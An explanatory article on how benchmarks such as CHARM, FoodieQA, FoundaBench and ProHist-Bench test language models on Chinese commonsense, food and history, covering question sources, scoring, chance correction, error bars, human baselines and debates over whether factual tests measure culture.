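# Testing language models on Chinese commonsense, food and history: what the benchmarks measure

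## What the tests are and how to read their scores

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text and generate text, including answers to questions. Since 2023, researchers have built many benchmarks to test these models on everyday life, cooking and history in China. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers or marking rules, used to compare models. The meaning of a high score is less settled. A model may do well because it has a working knowledge of how people in China live, or because it has stored many facts from Chinese text, and the percentage would be the same either way.

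One yes-or-no question in CHARM, the benchmark presented in *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning of LLMs* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), is whether there is a historical error in a scene where the poets Li Bai and Su Shi share a drink at the Yellow Crane Tower. The answer is yes, because Li Bai lived under the Tang dynasty and Su Shi under the Song, nearly three centuries later. A model could answer correctly by comparing the poets' dynasties or by guessing, so CHARM also includes direct questions about which dynasty each poet belonged to. These test recall, which means giving back a stored fact on direct request. The question about the scene tests application, which means using a fact to solve a problem that does not state it.

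*FoodieQA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of food with the template question "Which region is this dish a specialty of?" For *fuqi feipian*, literally "couple's lung slices", the answer is Sichuan. A model that answers correctly has linked the name to a province, but it may not know that the dish is sliced beef and ox tongue in chilli sauce, or who would order it and when.

The history example comes from ProHist-Bench (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*), which is built around the Keju, the examinations that selected Chinese officials for some 1,300 years. One task is to explain briefly how the Qing dynasty's inspection of candidates at the entrance prevented cheating. There are no answer choices, so a blind guess scores nothing, and a good answer shows that the model can set out facts in order. But historians have already written about these inspections,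 so a model could repeat their account well and still be unable to deal with two records that disagree.

### How a model answers, and who marks it

Yes/no and multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark. Software searches the reply for the chosen letter and compares it with the key, though even this can go wrong. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, 150 two-option questions about historical errors under several sets of instructions. Under one set, the model was told to write out its reasoning in Chinese before answering, which is called a chain of thought. (In the sample in OpenDataLab's *CHARM Findings*, Li Bai writes with a fountain pen. The sentence is judged wrong because he lived in the Tang dynasty and the pen is modern.) GPT-3.5 scored 17% with these instructions and 85% when told to restate the question in English first. Random guessing would score about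 50%, so ignorance cannot explain the 17%. More likely, many replies reached the length limit before answering or never gave the letter in a form the software could find.

A model can also pick the right letter without knowing the answer. *FoundaBench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a test of everyday and school knowledge, shifted the options around and gave credit only if the model chose correctly in every arrangement. With four options and four arrangements, a model that guesses at random each time passes one question in 256 on average. A model that always picks A would score about 25% on the ordinary version but zero on this one.

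Sun and colleagues chose short-answer questions to test recall because they mostly remove the guessing problem. But marking them requires deciding whether, for example, "Tang" and "the eighth century" both count as correct. For three of the four sets of recall questions, they used GPT-3.5 as a model judge, which is a language model that marks other models' answers. For the fourth and largest set, on films and music, they used fixed matching rules.

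Longer free-text answers need a rubric, a list of separate criteria, each with points. Questions in ProHist-Bench have 27 criteria on average. Defining a concept earns 2 points, citing evidence for a conclusion earns 4, and inventing a source loses 5. The score is the points earned minus the penalties, divided by the points available, and it can't go below zero. An answer that earns 20 of 50 available points but contains one invented source scores (20 − 5)/50, or 30%.

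A model judge does this marking too. Gao and colleagues had six candidate judges and a group of historians mark the same 50 answers, and picked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose marks correlated at 0.77 with the historians'. That is decent agreement about which answers are better. But a judge that is consistently too generous or too harsh can still correlate well with the historians, so the result supports the ranking of models more than their exact scores. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also among the 18 models tested.

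None of these formats dominates the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects and found that 40% used multiple choice and 46% used free responses. Many combined formats. The most common scoring method was exact matching against a key, used in 81% of benchmarks, while 17% used model judges. Bean and colleagues write that multiple choice is easy to score but open to gaming and rarely resembles real use, while free text is more realistic but harder to score.

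### Where the questions come from

The quickest way to make a Chinese test is to translate an English one, and the result is called a translated test. For the part of CHARM that covers globally shared knowledge, Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate English items, replaced the English names with common Chinese ones, and screened the results by hand. Apart from the names, the content of these questions still comes from English-speaking writers. In a native test, people from the community itself write the questions in Chinese.

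Exams provide many questions originally written in Chinese. FoundaBench draws on civil service papers, school exams and web quizzes. These questions have agreed answers and a known level of difficulty for people, but the answers are often public, so a model's training data may include the questions or their answers, a problem called contamination. To avoid this, FoodieQA uses photographs that people in China provided of their own meals and that had never been online.

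Writing questions by hand gives the most control but produces the fewest questions. For ProHist-Bench, six historians wrote 100 questions each from 125 reference works, and 400 of the 600 were kept. FoodieQA was partly automated. Native speakers filled in a table of 17 facts per dish, such as flavour, main ingredient and region. A set of rules then turned the table into questions, with wrong options taken from other entries in the same column. People checked the results and removed 135 bad text questions.

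The remaining method is to have a model write the questions. For FoundaBench, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 summaries of general knowledge and asked it for quiz questions. The first batch was too simple and the answer options were unbalanced, so they revised the instructions to require five options instead of four, and people removed unsuitable material. They used another model, InternLM, to correct the wording of questions in batches. InternLM comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as the benchmark and was later tested on it, which is a conflict of interest.

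Sun and colleagues gave each question, without its answer, to two annotators who could use search engines. A question passed only if both annotators reached the intended answer and found no fault with the question. About a fifth of the reasoning questions failed and went back to the authors, who kept, corrected or dropped them.

The filters also affect how hard each test is. FoundaBench removed questions that unusually few annotators could answer, on the grounds that the answers were not common sense. For ProHist-Bench, historians removed questions that were too easy. So if a model scores 80% on FoundaBench and 25% on ProHist-Bench, part of the gap comes from how the questions were chosen.

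XNLI (2018), XCOPA (2020) and XStoryCloze (2022) translated English material on inference and everyday reasoning into Chinese. Two native Chinese collections, CLUE and LogiQA, date from 2020, though neither was specifically about commonsense. Many tests built from exams or school and university subjects appeared in 2023, including C-Eval, CMMLU and GAOKAO-Bench, which is named after the university entrance exam. In 2024, CHARM, FoundaBench and FoodieQA covered daily life, regional cooking and popular culture, and short-answer tests of fact also appeared. In April 2026, ProHist-Bench applied the long rubrics that researchers were already using in medicine and law to history.

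### Two sums to do before believing a score

The first sum takes out lucky guesses. Let *a* be the raw accuracy and *c* the chance level, the score that random guessing would earn: 50% with two options, 25% with four. Then

chance-corrected accuracy = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Corrected for guessing, a score of 60% on a two-option test becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 20%. The 20% can be read as the share of questions the model can answer, since a model that could answer a fifth of them and guessed the rest at random would score 60% on average. With four options, 60% becomes 47%. The correction matters most for averages over mixed formats. The seven Chinese tasks in CHARM have chance levels between 25% and 50%, so random guessing would average 33%, and an average of 60% becomes about 40% after correction. The formula assumes that a model either can answer a question or guesses blindly, so the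 corrected score will be a little too high for a model that can rule out an obviously wrong option.

The second sum concerns luck in the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the researchers could have used. If a model gets a proportion *p* right on *n* questions, the standard error, a measure of how far the score would typically wander with a different draw, is

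standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% range runs 1.96 standard errors either way. CHARM's task on Chinese films and music has 50 questions, and Qwen-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 84% on it. The standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16/50), about 5.2 points, so the range is about ten points either way, from 74% to 94%. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek-67B, scored 92% on the same 50 questions. Eight points looks like a clear win, and it is four questions. Because the error shrinks with the square root of *n*, halving the range takes four times as many questions. On the 3,354 questions of FoundaBench, 84% would carry a range of little more than one point.

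Even ten points is probably an underestimate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this kind of formula usually gives error bars that are too small on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In an extreme case, a model that gets 50 out of 50 questions right has a standard error of zero, even though it might miss other questions.

Related questions add to the uncertainty. FoodieQA can contain several questions about one dish, and a model that has read about the dish is likely to do well on all of them, so they carry less information than the same number of questions about different dishes. Miller found that allowing for such clusters can triple the standard error. Scores can also vary between runs, because many models choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which accompanies a software library for this kind of statistics,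 points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

The gaps between models' scores usually become small as a test ages. A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Parts of CHARM were close to saturated from the start. On the 150 Chinese questions about historical errors, Qwen-72B scored 98% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 97%, a difference of two questions. A test can saturate because models have learned the subject or because its answers have leaked into their training data, and no one can tell which from the scores alone.

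Error bars also don't address the larger problem of whether these are the right questions. Fifty thousand questions about dishes and provinces would give a very precise score for matching dishes to provinces. Whether that score reflects an understanding of food culture is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Bean and colleagues found that 53% of the benchmarks they reviewed offered some evidence of construct validity. They single out commonsense as a hard case because a wrong answer may come from bad reasoning or a missing fact. They recommend testing the facts separately, as the paired dynasty questions do.

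### Which humans?

Papers often compare a model's score with a human one, and the result depends heavily on who the people were. The eight native speakers who checked FoodieQA came from various provinces and worked without search engines. They answered 56.2% of the 705 text questions correctly. On the 307 questions that fell within their own knowledge of food, they got 85.7% right, which implies about a third right on the rest, where they had to say they didn't know and guess. A model that scores 70% is therefore 14 points above the first human score and 16 points below the second. Both baselines are valid. The lower one shows how well a Chinese person does on food from the whole country, and the higher one is closer to what a local knows about local food, though it covers a different and more favorable set of questions.

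Human scores also vary with the language of the questions and the background of the person answering. One person with no special knowledge of Chinese food culture scored 46.5% on a sample of FoodieQA's single-photograph questions in English. The annotators, working in Chinese, had scored 74.4%. FoundaBench's human score of 68 for common sense is the average of the people who took the test, but its 60 for school subjects is the usual exam pass mark, not a measured result.

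About 20 history professors and doctoral students scored 29.33 out of 100 on ProHist-Bench from memory and 60.67 when they could consult books. The lower score is the comparison for a model working from memory, and the higher score is the comparison for a model using retrieval, in which a search finds documents and the model receives them before it answers. However, the search in Gao and colleagues' experiment covered only Chinese Wikipedia, which is a limited source for someone working on the Qing examinations.

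## Three views of what the tests measure

Human baselines and error bars help show how well a model did on a test, but not what the test measures. Researchers hold three views on that, and some hold more than one. Most people who build Chinese benchmarks believe that questions written in Chinese about Chinese life measure knowledge that users in China need. Critics, who draw mainly on anthropology and linguistics, object that facts about a country are not its culture. Others accept that the facts matter but trust only tests that require a model to use them.

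### The case for native questions

A translated test keeps the subjects its English-speaking writers chose. Li and colleagues say that translated tests leave out Chinese culture, regions, history and habits, so they can't fully show how a model performs in a Chinese setting. Sun and colleagues agree, and add that a benchmark should include these subjects because they matter when people in China use a model.

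Translated questions can also make a model look better informed than it is, because it can often answer them by repeating facts it learned from English text. The stated purpose of *MSQA* (2026), a short-answer test in 11 language groups, is to distinguish a model's fluency in a language from its knowledge of the culture. Its questions start from local sources, so a model is less likely to answer them correctly by carrying facts over from English.

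Li and colleagues want a native test to cover "fundamental knowledge", which they define as what a person of normal intelligence in society should or would have. They leave out specialist knowledge and facts that date quickly, because a model can get both from a database. To keep to what people would know, they dropped questions that unusually few annotators could answer. Deciding what people should know takes judgment, and for school subjects they follow the curriculum, on the grounds that almost everyone in China has been through it.

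Sun and colleagues covered seven areas: history, traditional culture and arts, daily life and customs, entertainment, public figures, geography, and the Chinese language. They took people, works and places from university entrance exams, the review site Douban and the sports forum Hupu, and kept only those well known in China.

The best argument for such lists is that people rely on shared knowledge, which linguists call common ground, without stating it. A user who wants a Mid-Autumn Festival message for a client will not explain the festival first, and a model without that knowledge can't help. One can think a model should have common ground without believing that it is the whole of a culture.

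Some researchers make the stronger claim that these tests measure cultural understanding. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with direct questions on history, literature, poetry and related subjects, and uses the results to assess their "understanding of traditional Chinese culture". The critics do not accept that correct answers show an understanding of culture.

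### What researchers mean by culture

In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. At most, the papers described it very broadly, such as the way of life that distinguishes one group from another. In practice, the choice of dataset determined what culture meant. A researcher who tests knowledge of festivals in Indonesia has in effect defined culture as festivals and the group as Indonesians.

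Adilazuarda and colleagues call these stand-ins proxies and sort them into two kinds. Demographic proxies pick out a group of people, for example by country, language or religion. Semantic proxies pick out a subject, such as food or values. Every test has one of each. FoodieQA, for example, combines China with food. Of the 90 papers in their survey, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. Of the 55 papers that used semantic proxies, 25 dealt with emotions and values. The survey found no work on kinship, a large gap for Chinese, which has different words for a father's elder and younger brothers.

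The survey also borrows anthropology's distinction between thin and thick descriptions of a custom. A thin description is an outsider's account of what people do, and a thick one adds how the people themselves explain it. "Families in northern China eat dumplings at New Year" is thin. A thick description would include who makes the dumplings, what the family talks about meanwhile, and what it means when a son doesn't come home for them. Most test questions have room only for the thin version. Adilazuarda and colleagues think digital text rarely captures the thick version either, in which case the training data already lacks most of it.

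AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, sorted 20 benchmarks by the idea of culture behind them. They found four:

- knowledge: facts, traditions and symbols that people can recall or identify;
- preference: attitudes that a group shares, usually taken from surveys;
- dynamics: what people do in a particular setting, through talk and stories;
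- bias: the stereotypes that a model repeats.

Most of the 20 prominent benchmarks are based on knowledge or preference. None of the Chinese tests described so far was among them, but CHARM, FoundaBench and FoodieQA would all belong mainly under knowledge.

### Why critics say facts are not enough

For *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) read the limitations sections of 57 benchmark papers from 2022 to 2024. In 40% of the papers, the researchers conceded that they had covered only a few cultures. In 28%, they said that their categories were too coarse to show variation within a group, and in 12%, that a fixed dataset can't capture changes in a culture. Zhou and colleagues think these problems all come from the lack of a theory of culture, so collecting more data, as researchers usually promise to do, won't help.

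One theory of culture comes from sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to place themselves and others socially. On this theory, people continually make culture through their dealings with each other. In one study, two Latina high school students belong to rival gangs. One asks the other, in Spanish, what she is looking at. The other tells her not to bother with Spanish, because hers isn't that good. They are quarreling over who can claim to be Mexican, and in doing so they confirm that speaking Spanish counts towards that claim. A list of facts about the group would include that its members speak Spanish, but would leave out how they use the language to dispute who is Mexican.

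Many datasets consist of statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted", which researchers have extracted from online discussion. Zhou and colleagues use the example of "pop", the Midwestern American word for fizzy drinks. Saying "pop" shows that a person comes from the Midwest, but plenty of people who say "soda" also know that Midwesterners say "pop". Online discussion of a culture mostly contains things people say about a group, such as the fact that Midwesterners say "pop". Linguists call a form that people comment on in this way a stereotype, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that such datasets can teach a model only stereotypes.

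Customs that nobody thinks worth mentioning therefore never enter the data, and a reputation can last longer than the practice behind it. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that go back to the city's immigrant, industrial working class, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

This argument is strong against facts collected from web discussion but weaker against much of what the Chinese tests contain. Li Bai's dynasty is not a stereotype, and neither is a dish's main ingredient when the person who named it grew up eating the dish. The regional questions are harder to classify. People all over China say that *fuqi feipian* is a Sichuan specialty, and they would keep saying so even if families in Sichuan stopped eating it.

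In *Culture is Everywhere* (2025), Oh, Cha and colleagues make a broader attack on what they call the "trivia-centered paradigm". They agree that knowing cultural facts is important, but they object that researchers look for culture only in tests labeled as cultural, when it affects every choice in an evaluation.

Culture affects the task, the ratings and the conversation. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, and a test of email writing based on English habits would give no credit for this. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale while Americans readily gave high scores, so the same rating can mean different things. In conversation, the Korean for "Good question!" is grammatical but sounds odd as a reply, and one Korean user felt a bit offended when ChatGPT dropped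 polite speech. By the same reasoning, a model could answer every question in CHARM correctly and still use the wrong tone in an email to a user's boss.

Later critics have extended the argument to which facts tests accept. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's short-answer test in English, and found that every question depended on English-language archives for verification. A Chinese test that draws on Chinese archives would remove the English bias, but it would still rely on archives and so miss what a cook learns by standing next to another cook.

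Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that a model's cultural performance depends partly on who wrote the task and how they framed it, so it is not a fixed property of the model. If so, a statement like "this model scores 80% on Chinese culture" is incomplete unless it specifies the task and who wrote the questions.

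### When a country stands in for a culture

Critics attack nationality more often than any other proxy for culture. It was the demographic proxy in 36% of the papers that Zhou and colleagues read, and AlKhamissi and colleagues fault six benchmarks for using it, including two that attach norms to countries with phrases like "In Chinese culture...". They object that politics, migration and colonial history produced today's borders, so there is no reason to expect each country to have a single culture. A border can also divide a culture, and emigrants take their culture with them.

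A test can mark correct answers wrong if its answer key reflects only one region's customs. At the winter solstice, many families in northern China eat dumplings, while many in the south eat *tangyuan*, sweet balls of glutinous rice. If a question about what Chinese people eat at the solstice accepts only dumplings, a model that answers *tangyuan* loses a point. *Common to Whom?* (2026), which is about India, concludes that cultural commonsense is regional rather than national, and names China among the countries with the same problem. Minorities may fare worse than regions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a review of 105 cultural benchmarks that classed 97.1% as focused on the majority.

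Hiring local people to write the answer key does not remove disagreement about the answers. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed least when they judged situations from their own country, perhaps because familiar norms seem more open to negotiation. This is a problem for native tests, because the people best placed to write the answers may also disagree about them most. The problem is worse for questions about manners than for questions about dynasties, because locals can look up the dynasties in a book.

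One remedy is to use cultural consensus theory, as *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) does, instead of taking the answer key as given. The method estimates from people's answers how much a group agrees and how close each person comes to the shared view. The paper includes models as extra respondents. If the models' answers agree with each other more than people's answers do, the models make the culture look more uniform than it is.

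A country's name can also give a model too little information. NormAd-ETI is a set of 2,615 short stories about etiquette from 75 countries. A model has to judge whether the behavior in each story is acceptable, unacceptable or neither. "Neither" is supposed to mean that the rule behind the question doesn't apply to the story, but in one version of the test the model is told only the country, not the rule. In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) separated two judgments that had been combined in a single score: whether a rule applies, and whether the behavior complies with it. Models given only the country could barely tell whether a rule applied, though they still judged compliance fairly well.

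Nationality still has some use. *Whose Norms?* also reports that country explained more of the variation in judgments than age or gender. AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several, alongside local, diasporic and transnational ties.

### Knowing a fact and using it

The third view is more about what a correct answer proves than about what culture is. In *CulturalMenuBench*, Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask whether models understand cooking or only pick out surface patterns when given candidate answers. A model choosing among four dish names can pick the best match without knowing how the dish is made or why it belongs to one region's cooking and not another's. High scores on such questions create what Zeng and colleagues call a "capability illusion".

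In one view, understanding a cuisine includes looking at the steps of a recipe, working out which techniques and ingredients go together, and placing the result in a region. The study that takes this view therefore uses photographs of each cooking step as well as the finished dish. Such tasks may be harder for reasons unrelated to cuisine, such as an unfamiliar question format. To control for format, the study compares ordinary matching questions with questions about China's regional cuisines, both with four options. If a model does well on one set and badly on the other, the format can't explain the difference.

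Gao and colleagues make a similar argument about history. Historians start by retrieving facts, but they also set documents in their social and political context, reason from evidence and combine interpretations. Tests of general historical knowledge leave these skills out, so they make it easy to overestimate a model. This is why historians wrote the ProHist-Bench rubrics, and why the rubrics give more weight to evidence than to definitions. Automatic measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer can't measure whether its argument is sound.

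*Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) makes the same distinction in testing models on bazi, traditional Chinese fortune-telling from the date and hour of birth, and reports theory questions and case questions separately. Manuals give the rules, but answering a case question also requires deciding which rules matter for a particular birth. *CulturALL* (2026) defines multicultural competence as both storing cultural knowledge and applying it flexibly in realistic situations. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026) divides the field into awareness, sensitivity and competence, each with its own observable behavior, and notes that current tests mostly probe awareness.

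Recall questions can also show knowledge, so the strictest form of this view, that only tests of use can, goes too far. A model that can name the dynasty Li Bai lived under, without being given options, has that fact. The answer doesn't show whether the model will use the fact when nobody mentions dynasties. But a model may fail a reasoning question only because it lacks the fact, so tests of use also need matching recall questions, like those in CHARM.

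### What each side says to the others

Benchmark builders can answer the critics that measurement has to start with something concrete. Adilazuarda and colleagues complain about missing definitions but still call the use of proxies a "wholly sensible strategy", and Bagheri Nezhad describes proxies as partial windows onto a culture. The alternatives also have problems. Oh and colleagues themselves cite a study in which irrelevant changes to the prompt moved models' answers to opinion surveys as much as naming a different culture did. A question about the Tang dynasty, though perhaps dull, has a fixed correct answer.

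The critics' evidence is also limited, because *Culture is Not Trivia*, *Culture is Everywhere* and *Hire Your Anthropologist!* are position papers. They make a good case that fact-based tests leave things out, but they can't show how much the omissions matter in practice, for example whether the model with the best factual score would also do best on a test of manners.

The critics reply that having native writers choose the facts still treats culture as a set of facts. They could also question Li and colleagues' claim that fundamental knowledge "will not change over time". The claim is reasonable for basic physics but doubtful for entertainment, which FoundaBench also covers. CHARM's film and sports questions will become outdated even faster.

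Zhou and colleagues propose a more modest goal, localization, which means adapting a particular product to particular users. A recipe app might suggest local substitutes for ingredients. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality. The benchmark builders partly share this focus on users, since they justify native tests by what Chinese users need. But a national list of facts is a poor guide to those needs until someone specifies which users and for what purpose.

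Critics can object that tests of application still rely on an answer key, even when the questions are harder. A model may need several steps of reasoning to assign a dish to Anhui cuisine, but its answer is still a label. In CulturalMenuBench, the first author judged whether each dish was typical of its cuisine and checked the judgment against reference works. Gao and colleagues discarded questions that were too contested for stable marking criteria. This makes the marking fairer, but it also removes some of the disputes that critics regard as part of culture. The reference answers do list competing views on unsettled points.

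People who favor application tests have a good answer, which is that if culture lies in practice, a test can give the model a task and mark the result. In one ProHist-Bench task, the model writes an examination essay as a Qing dynasty candidate, following the rules of the genre and avoiding forbidden characters. Writing the essay is closer to practice than answering any question about the examinations, and it can still be scored.

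Benchmark builders have their own two objections to such tasks. The tasks mix abilities, so a model may fail to place a dish because it misread a photograph, or write a bad Qing essay because its classical Chinese is weak. They also take a lot of work to build, so the tests can end up small. Zeng and colleagues started with about 240,000 recipe records and ended with 587 dishes. ProHist-Bench has only 400 questions, which widens its error bars.

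Much of this disagreement is about what to call the thing being measured. Few critics would object to calling FoundaBench a test of widely known facts, and benchmark builders, if pressed, would mostly agree that 3,354 multiple-choice questions can't cover all of Chinese culture. But the three views also lead to different predictions about how models will behave, which can be tested.

### Where evidence could decide

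The main argument for native tests would matter much less in practice if models ranked in the same order on translated and native questions. Bagheri Nezhad cites evidence from another benchmark that rankings can change when only culturally sensitive questions are scored. CHARM allows a closer comparison because it has the same types of task in a global and a Chinese version.

A second dispute is whether high scores reflect recall of published text. A model that has memorized exam and quiz answers may know little else about the subject, so such contamination matters most to people who treat factual scores as a measure of general knowledge.

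Another question is whether models that recognize dishes and recall dates can also use that knowledge. If they did equally well on the harder tasks in CulturalMenuBench and ProHist-Bench, simpler factual tests would be enough. A large gap would support Zeng and Gao and their colleagues, provided that poor visual perception or weak classical Chinese couldn't explain it.

Whose culture the tests describe depends partly on how much people's answers vary between provinces, generations and ethnic groups. If they hardly varied, a single national answer key would be a harmless simplification. The more they vary, the more a high score reflects familiarity with the group that wrote the key.

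A final question is whether models with high factual scores also give answers that suit the person and the situation. *CuBEs* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's textbook understanding of cultural values conflicted with how it operated in practice. CultureScope is one attempt to test more than isolated facts. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) describes it as covering institutional norms, behavior and core values in 140 dimensions. If factual scores did closely predict suitable answers, someone choosing a model for users in China could safely rely on those scores, even if the critics are right that facts are not culture.

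## Commonsense: do questions about China measure what translated questions miss?

Before CHARM, researchers mainly tested models' common sense in Chinese with three sets of questions translated from English. The oldest is *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Professional translators put its 5,000 test questions into 14 languages, according to *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018). In *XCOPA* (2020), the model reads a statement like "the man's umbrella turned inside out" and picks the likelier of two causes or two results. The third set, XStoryCloze, consists of four-sentence stories, each with a sensible ending and a wrong one. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation*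 (2024) lists ten languages besides English for it, including Chinese.

### What translation keeps and loses

Translation keeps the questions the same in every language. If a model gets 80% on the English version and 60% on the Chinese one, the choice of questions can't explain the gap, though a clumsy translation might. Much everyday reasoning also still applies after translation, because wind can turn an umbrella inside out in any country.

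Some questions don't work in translation. For *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than 100 languages, native speakers checked translations of English questions. One question relied on the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both, so the organizers dropped it. The bigger problem is subject matter. A translated story about Thanksgiving dinner is still about Thanksgiving, so it doesn't test knowledge of Chinese customs such as sweeping the family graves at Qingming.

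Early results suggest that the three tests depended little on knowledge of life in China. The best simple method that Conneau and colleagues tried on XNLI was to translate the test questions into English and have an English system answer them. *XCOPA* reports a similar result, and *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) also found translation into English hard to beat. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2023), a small model called XGLM scored 56.2% on the Chinese version of XStoryCloze, where guessing would score 50%, and 61.6% after the questions were machine-translated into English. Translation presumably works because the questions were first written in English and lose little when translated back.

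A related trick is to leave the question in its original language and have the model reason about it in English. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) set a new record on XCOPA this way. These results encouraged the view that models reason better in English, whatever language the user writes in.

### American exam questions in Chinese

Translated questions also carry over cultural content from the original test. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of this content there is in MMLU, a widely used English test of 57 school, university and professional subjects. MMLU tests knowledge rather than common sense, but developers often report results on translated versions as a measure of how good a model is in other languages.

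Singh and colleagues took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people judge each one. They found that 792 questions, or 28%, required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, mostly on questions about the United States, and North America and Europe accounted for 84.9% of the region labels. The instructions for one subject, moral scenarios, specify US moral standards, so the Chinese version of the test measures knowledge of American moral standards and almost no knowledge of Chinese ones. A better translation would not change this, since professional translators working for OpenAI produced the Chinese text.

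Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on the whole sample and again on each part of it. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on the questions that didn't depend on culture, compared with 5.7 on those that did, where Chinese and Hindi were among the most affected languages.

That comparison is somewhat lopsided. The culture-free questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. The culture-dependent part is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier, and its subjects differ, with 56% humanities and 3% science and mathematics, compared with 10% and 45% in the culture-free part. A model that is good at humanities would move up whether or not it knew anything about culture. The moves were also small in widely used languages such as Chinese, where models that changed places moved by little more than one place on average. And since the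 culture-dependent questions are mostly about American culture, the comparison doesn't show how models would rank on questions about China.

*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compares test scores with the votes of people who rate models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For Chinese, scores on the exam-based CMMLU had a correlation of 0.68 with the votes, while scores on two translated versions of MMLU had correlations of 0.47 and 0.49. The native test was therefore a better guide to which models Chinese-language users preferred, though this doesn't show that its cultural content was the reason.

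Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, object that such comparisons do not account for strong models doing well on nearly everything. They tested 29 models in five Nordic and Baltic languages and compared translated MMLU with tests written in each language. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Agreement with translated MMLU was 0.89 for Swedish entrance and licensing exams and 0.51 for questions about Swedish people and events. After they controlled for each model's size and Swedish reading ability, the translated score did not significantly improve predictions of which models would do well on the questions about Swedish people and events.

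This looks like good support for native tests, but the Swedish facts test was the only one with free-text answers, so the format may account for part of the disagreement. A Norwegian broadcaster's quiz, full of questions on Norwegian culture and current affairs, still agreed with translated MMLU at 0.85. Local subject matter therefore doesn't necessarily change how models rank, and we can't assume that Chinese results would resemble either the Swedish or the Norwegian ones.

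### The two versions of CHARM

Questions written in Chinese are not necessarily about China. *CORECODE* (2023) is a set of Chinese dialogues between two people, in which annotators marked pieces of commonsense knowledge and sorted them into 9 domains and 37 narrower "slots". Tasks included filling in missing knowledge and finding a phrase that conflicted with common sense. ChatGPT named the right domain 27.5% of the time and the right slot 8.4% of the time, compared with about 11% and 3% for blind guessing. These scores are low partly because the model has to learn the dataset's labels. Sun and colleagues class CORECODE as a native test without specifically Chinese content, so it can't show what such content adds.

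CHARM can, because it has two versions of each of its seven tasks, one global and one Chinese. Each version has 900 questions:

- Anachronism Judgment (150): Beethoven composes on an electronic piano; Sun Yat-sen takes a high-speed train from Wuchang to Nanjing.
- Time Understanding (100): the date ten days before the first day of 2007; the traditional name of the year five years before a *jiazi* year.
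- Sequence Understanding (100): the Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages in order; Sun Wu, the First Emperor, Li Bai and Yuan Shikai in order.
- Movie and Music Recommendation (50): a film like *Batman*, *The Mask*, *The Fugitive* and *Pretty Woman*; a song like four hits by Jay Chou.
- Sport Understanding (200): whether it is believable that Kobe Bryant scores off the backboard, or that the table tennis player Zhang Yining dunks.
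- Natural Language Inference (100): the XNLI format, with sentences about having friends all over the world, or about winter in Sanya.
- Reading Comprehension (200): an argument about water pollution; a complaint that business has turned the Mid-Autumn Festival into a "mooncake festival".

The Chinese questions require more knowledge of China in some tasks than in others. The passage about mooncakes contains everything needed to answer its question, so a model could get it right without any knowledge of the Mid-Autumn Festival. But to answer the question about Zhang Yining, a model needs to know that she played table tennis, because the sentence never mentions the sport.

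Sun and colleagues tested 19 models, all long since replaced. Seven were trained mainly on English, and Chinese developers had built the other 12 with Chinese in mind. For the main results, they used the instructions that worked best on average for each group, which told the English-oriented models to restate the question in English first and the Chinese-oriented models to reason in Chinese.

GPT-4 came first on the global version and second to Qwen-72B on the Chinese one. LLaMA-2-70B, from the American company Meta, did much worse on the Chinese version. The "72B" and "70B" in these names give the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The last two columns of the table leave out Time Understanding.

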